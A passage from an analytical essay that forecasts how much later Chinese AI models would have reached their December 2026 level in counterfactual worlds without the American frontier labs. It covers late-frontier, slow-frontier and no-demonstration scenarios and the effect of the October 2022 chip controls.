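These are good reasons to expect that China would carry on if America stopped now. Chinese companies already have trained staff, large data centres, paying customers and a product that works. The reasons apply much less to 2018, when Chinese companies had few of these things. Alesziegler's argument also requires somebody else to be ahead, since it depends on Chinese leaders resenting being behind. An essay in The Wire China describes the race to AGI as one between American companies that use the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification. If that is right, removing three of those companies would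 have weakened the race in both countries.

### Conditional forecasts

The ranges below estimate how much later Chinese models would have reached the level they had in December 2026.

| World | Delay to Chinese AI | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Late frontier | 1 to 3 years | How soon another rich company would have paid for very large general-purpose models |
| Slow frontier | 2 to 6 years, most likely about 5 | Whether China could innovate faster than half the frontier's actual speed |
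| No demonstration | 7 to 15 years | How soon a Chinese company or the state would have taken the risk without an example |

The estimated range for how late the frontier would have arrived depends more on judgements about Google than about China. Google's large translation model suggests a delay of about one year, while its reluctance to release chatbots that might harm its search business suggests three or more. If Google had been five years late, China would have been roughly five years late too, unless a Chinese lab had gone first.

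If the frontier is slow, the delay is two years for a largely independent follower and five or six years for the others. The evidence on λ favours the upper part of the range.

Without a demonstration, a λ between a third and a half of the frontier's speed gives a delay of about 5 to 10 years. The table adds two to five years for someone to decide the experiment is worth funding, and this addition is the least certain figure. The hydrogen bomb and the electric buses show that the Chinese state can commit quickly, but only to a goal it already believes in.

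Without OpenAI or Anthropic to make AGI look near, the American chip controls of October 2022 might have come later or been weaker, since Transformer reports that worry about AGI partly drove them. Chinese labs would then have had more Nvidia chips for their own research. If the controls halved the computing power available for Chinese experiments, Tadepalli's equation for research speed implies that original research would run about 37 per cent faster without them. That would raise the mixed follower's λ from 0.25 to 0.34. In a world with no demonstration, its delay would fall from ten years to about six, not counting the wait for someone to fund the first large model.
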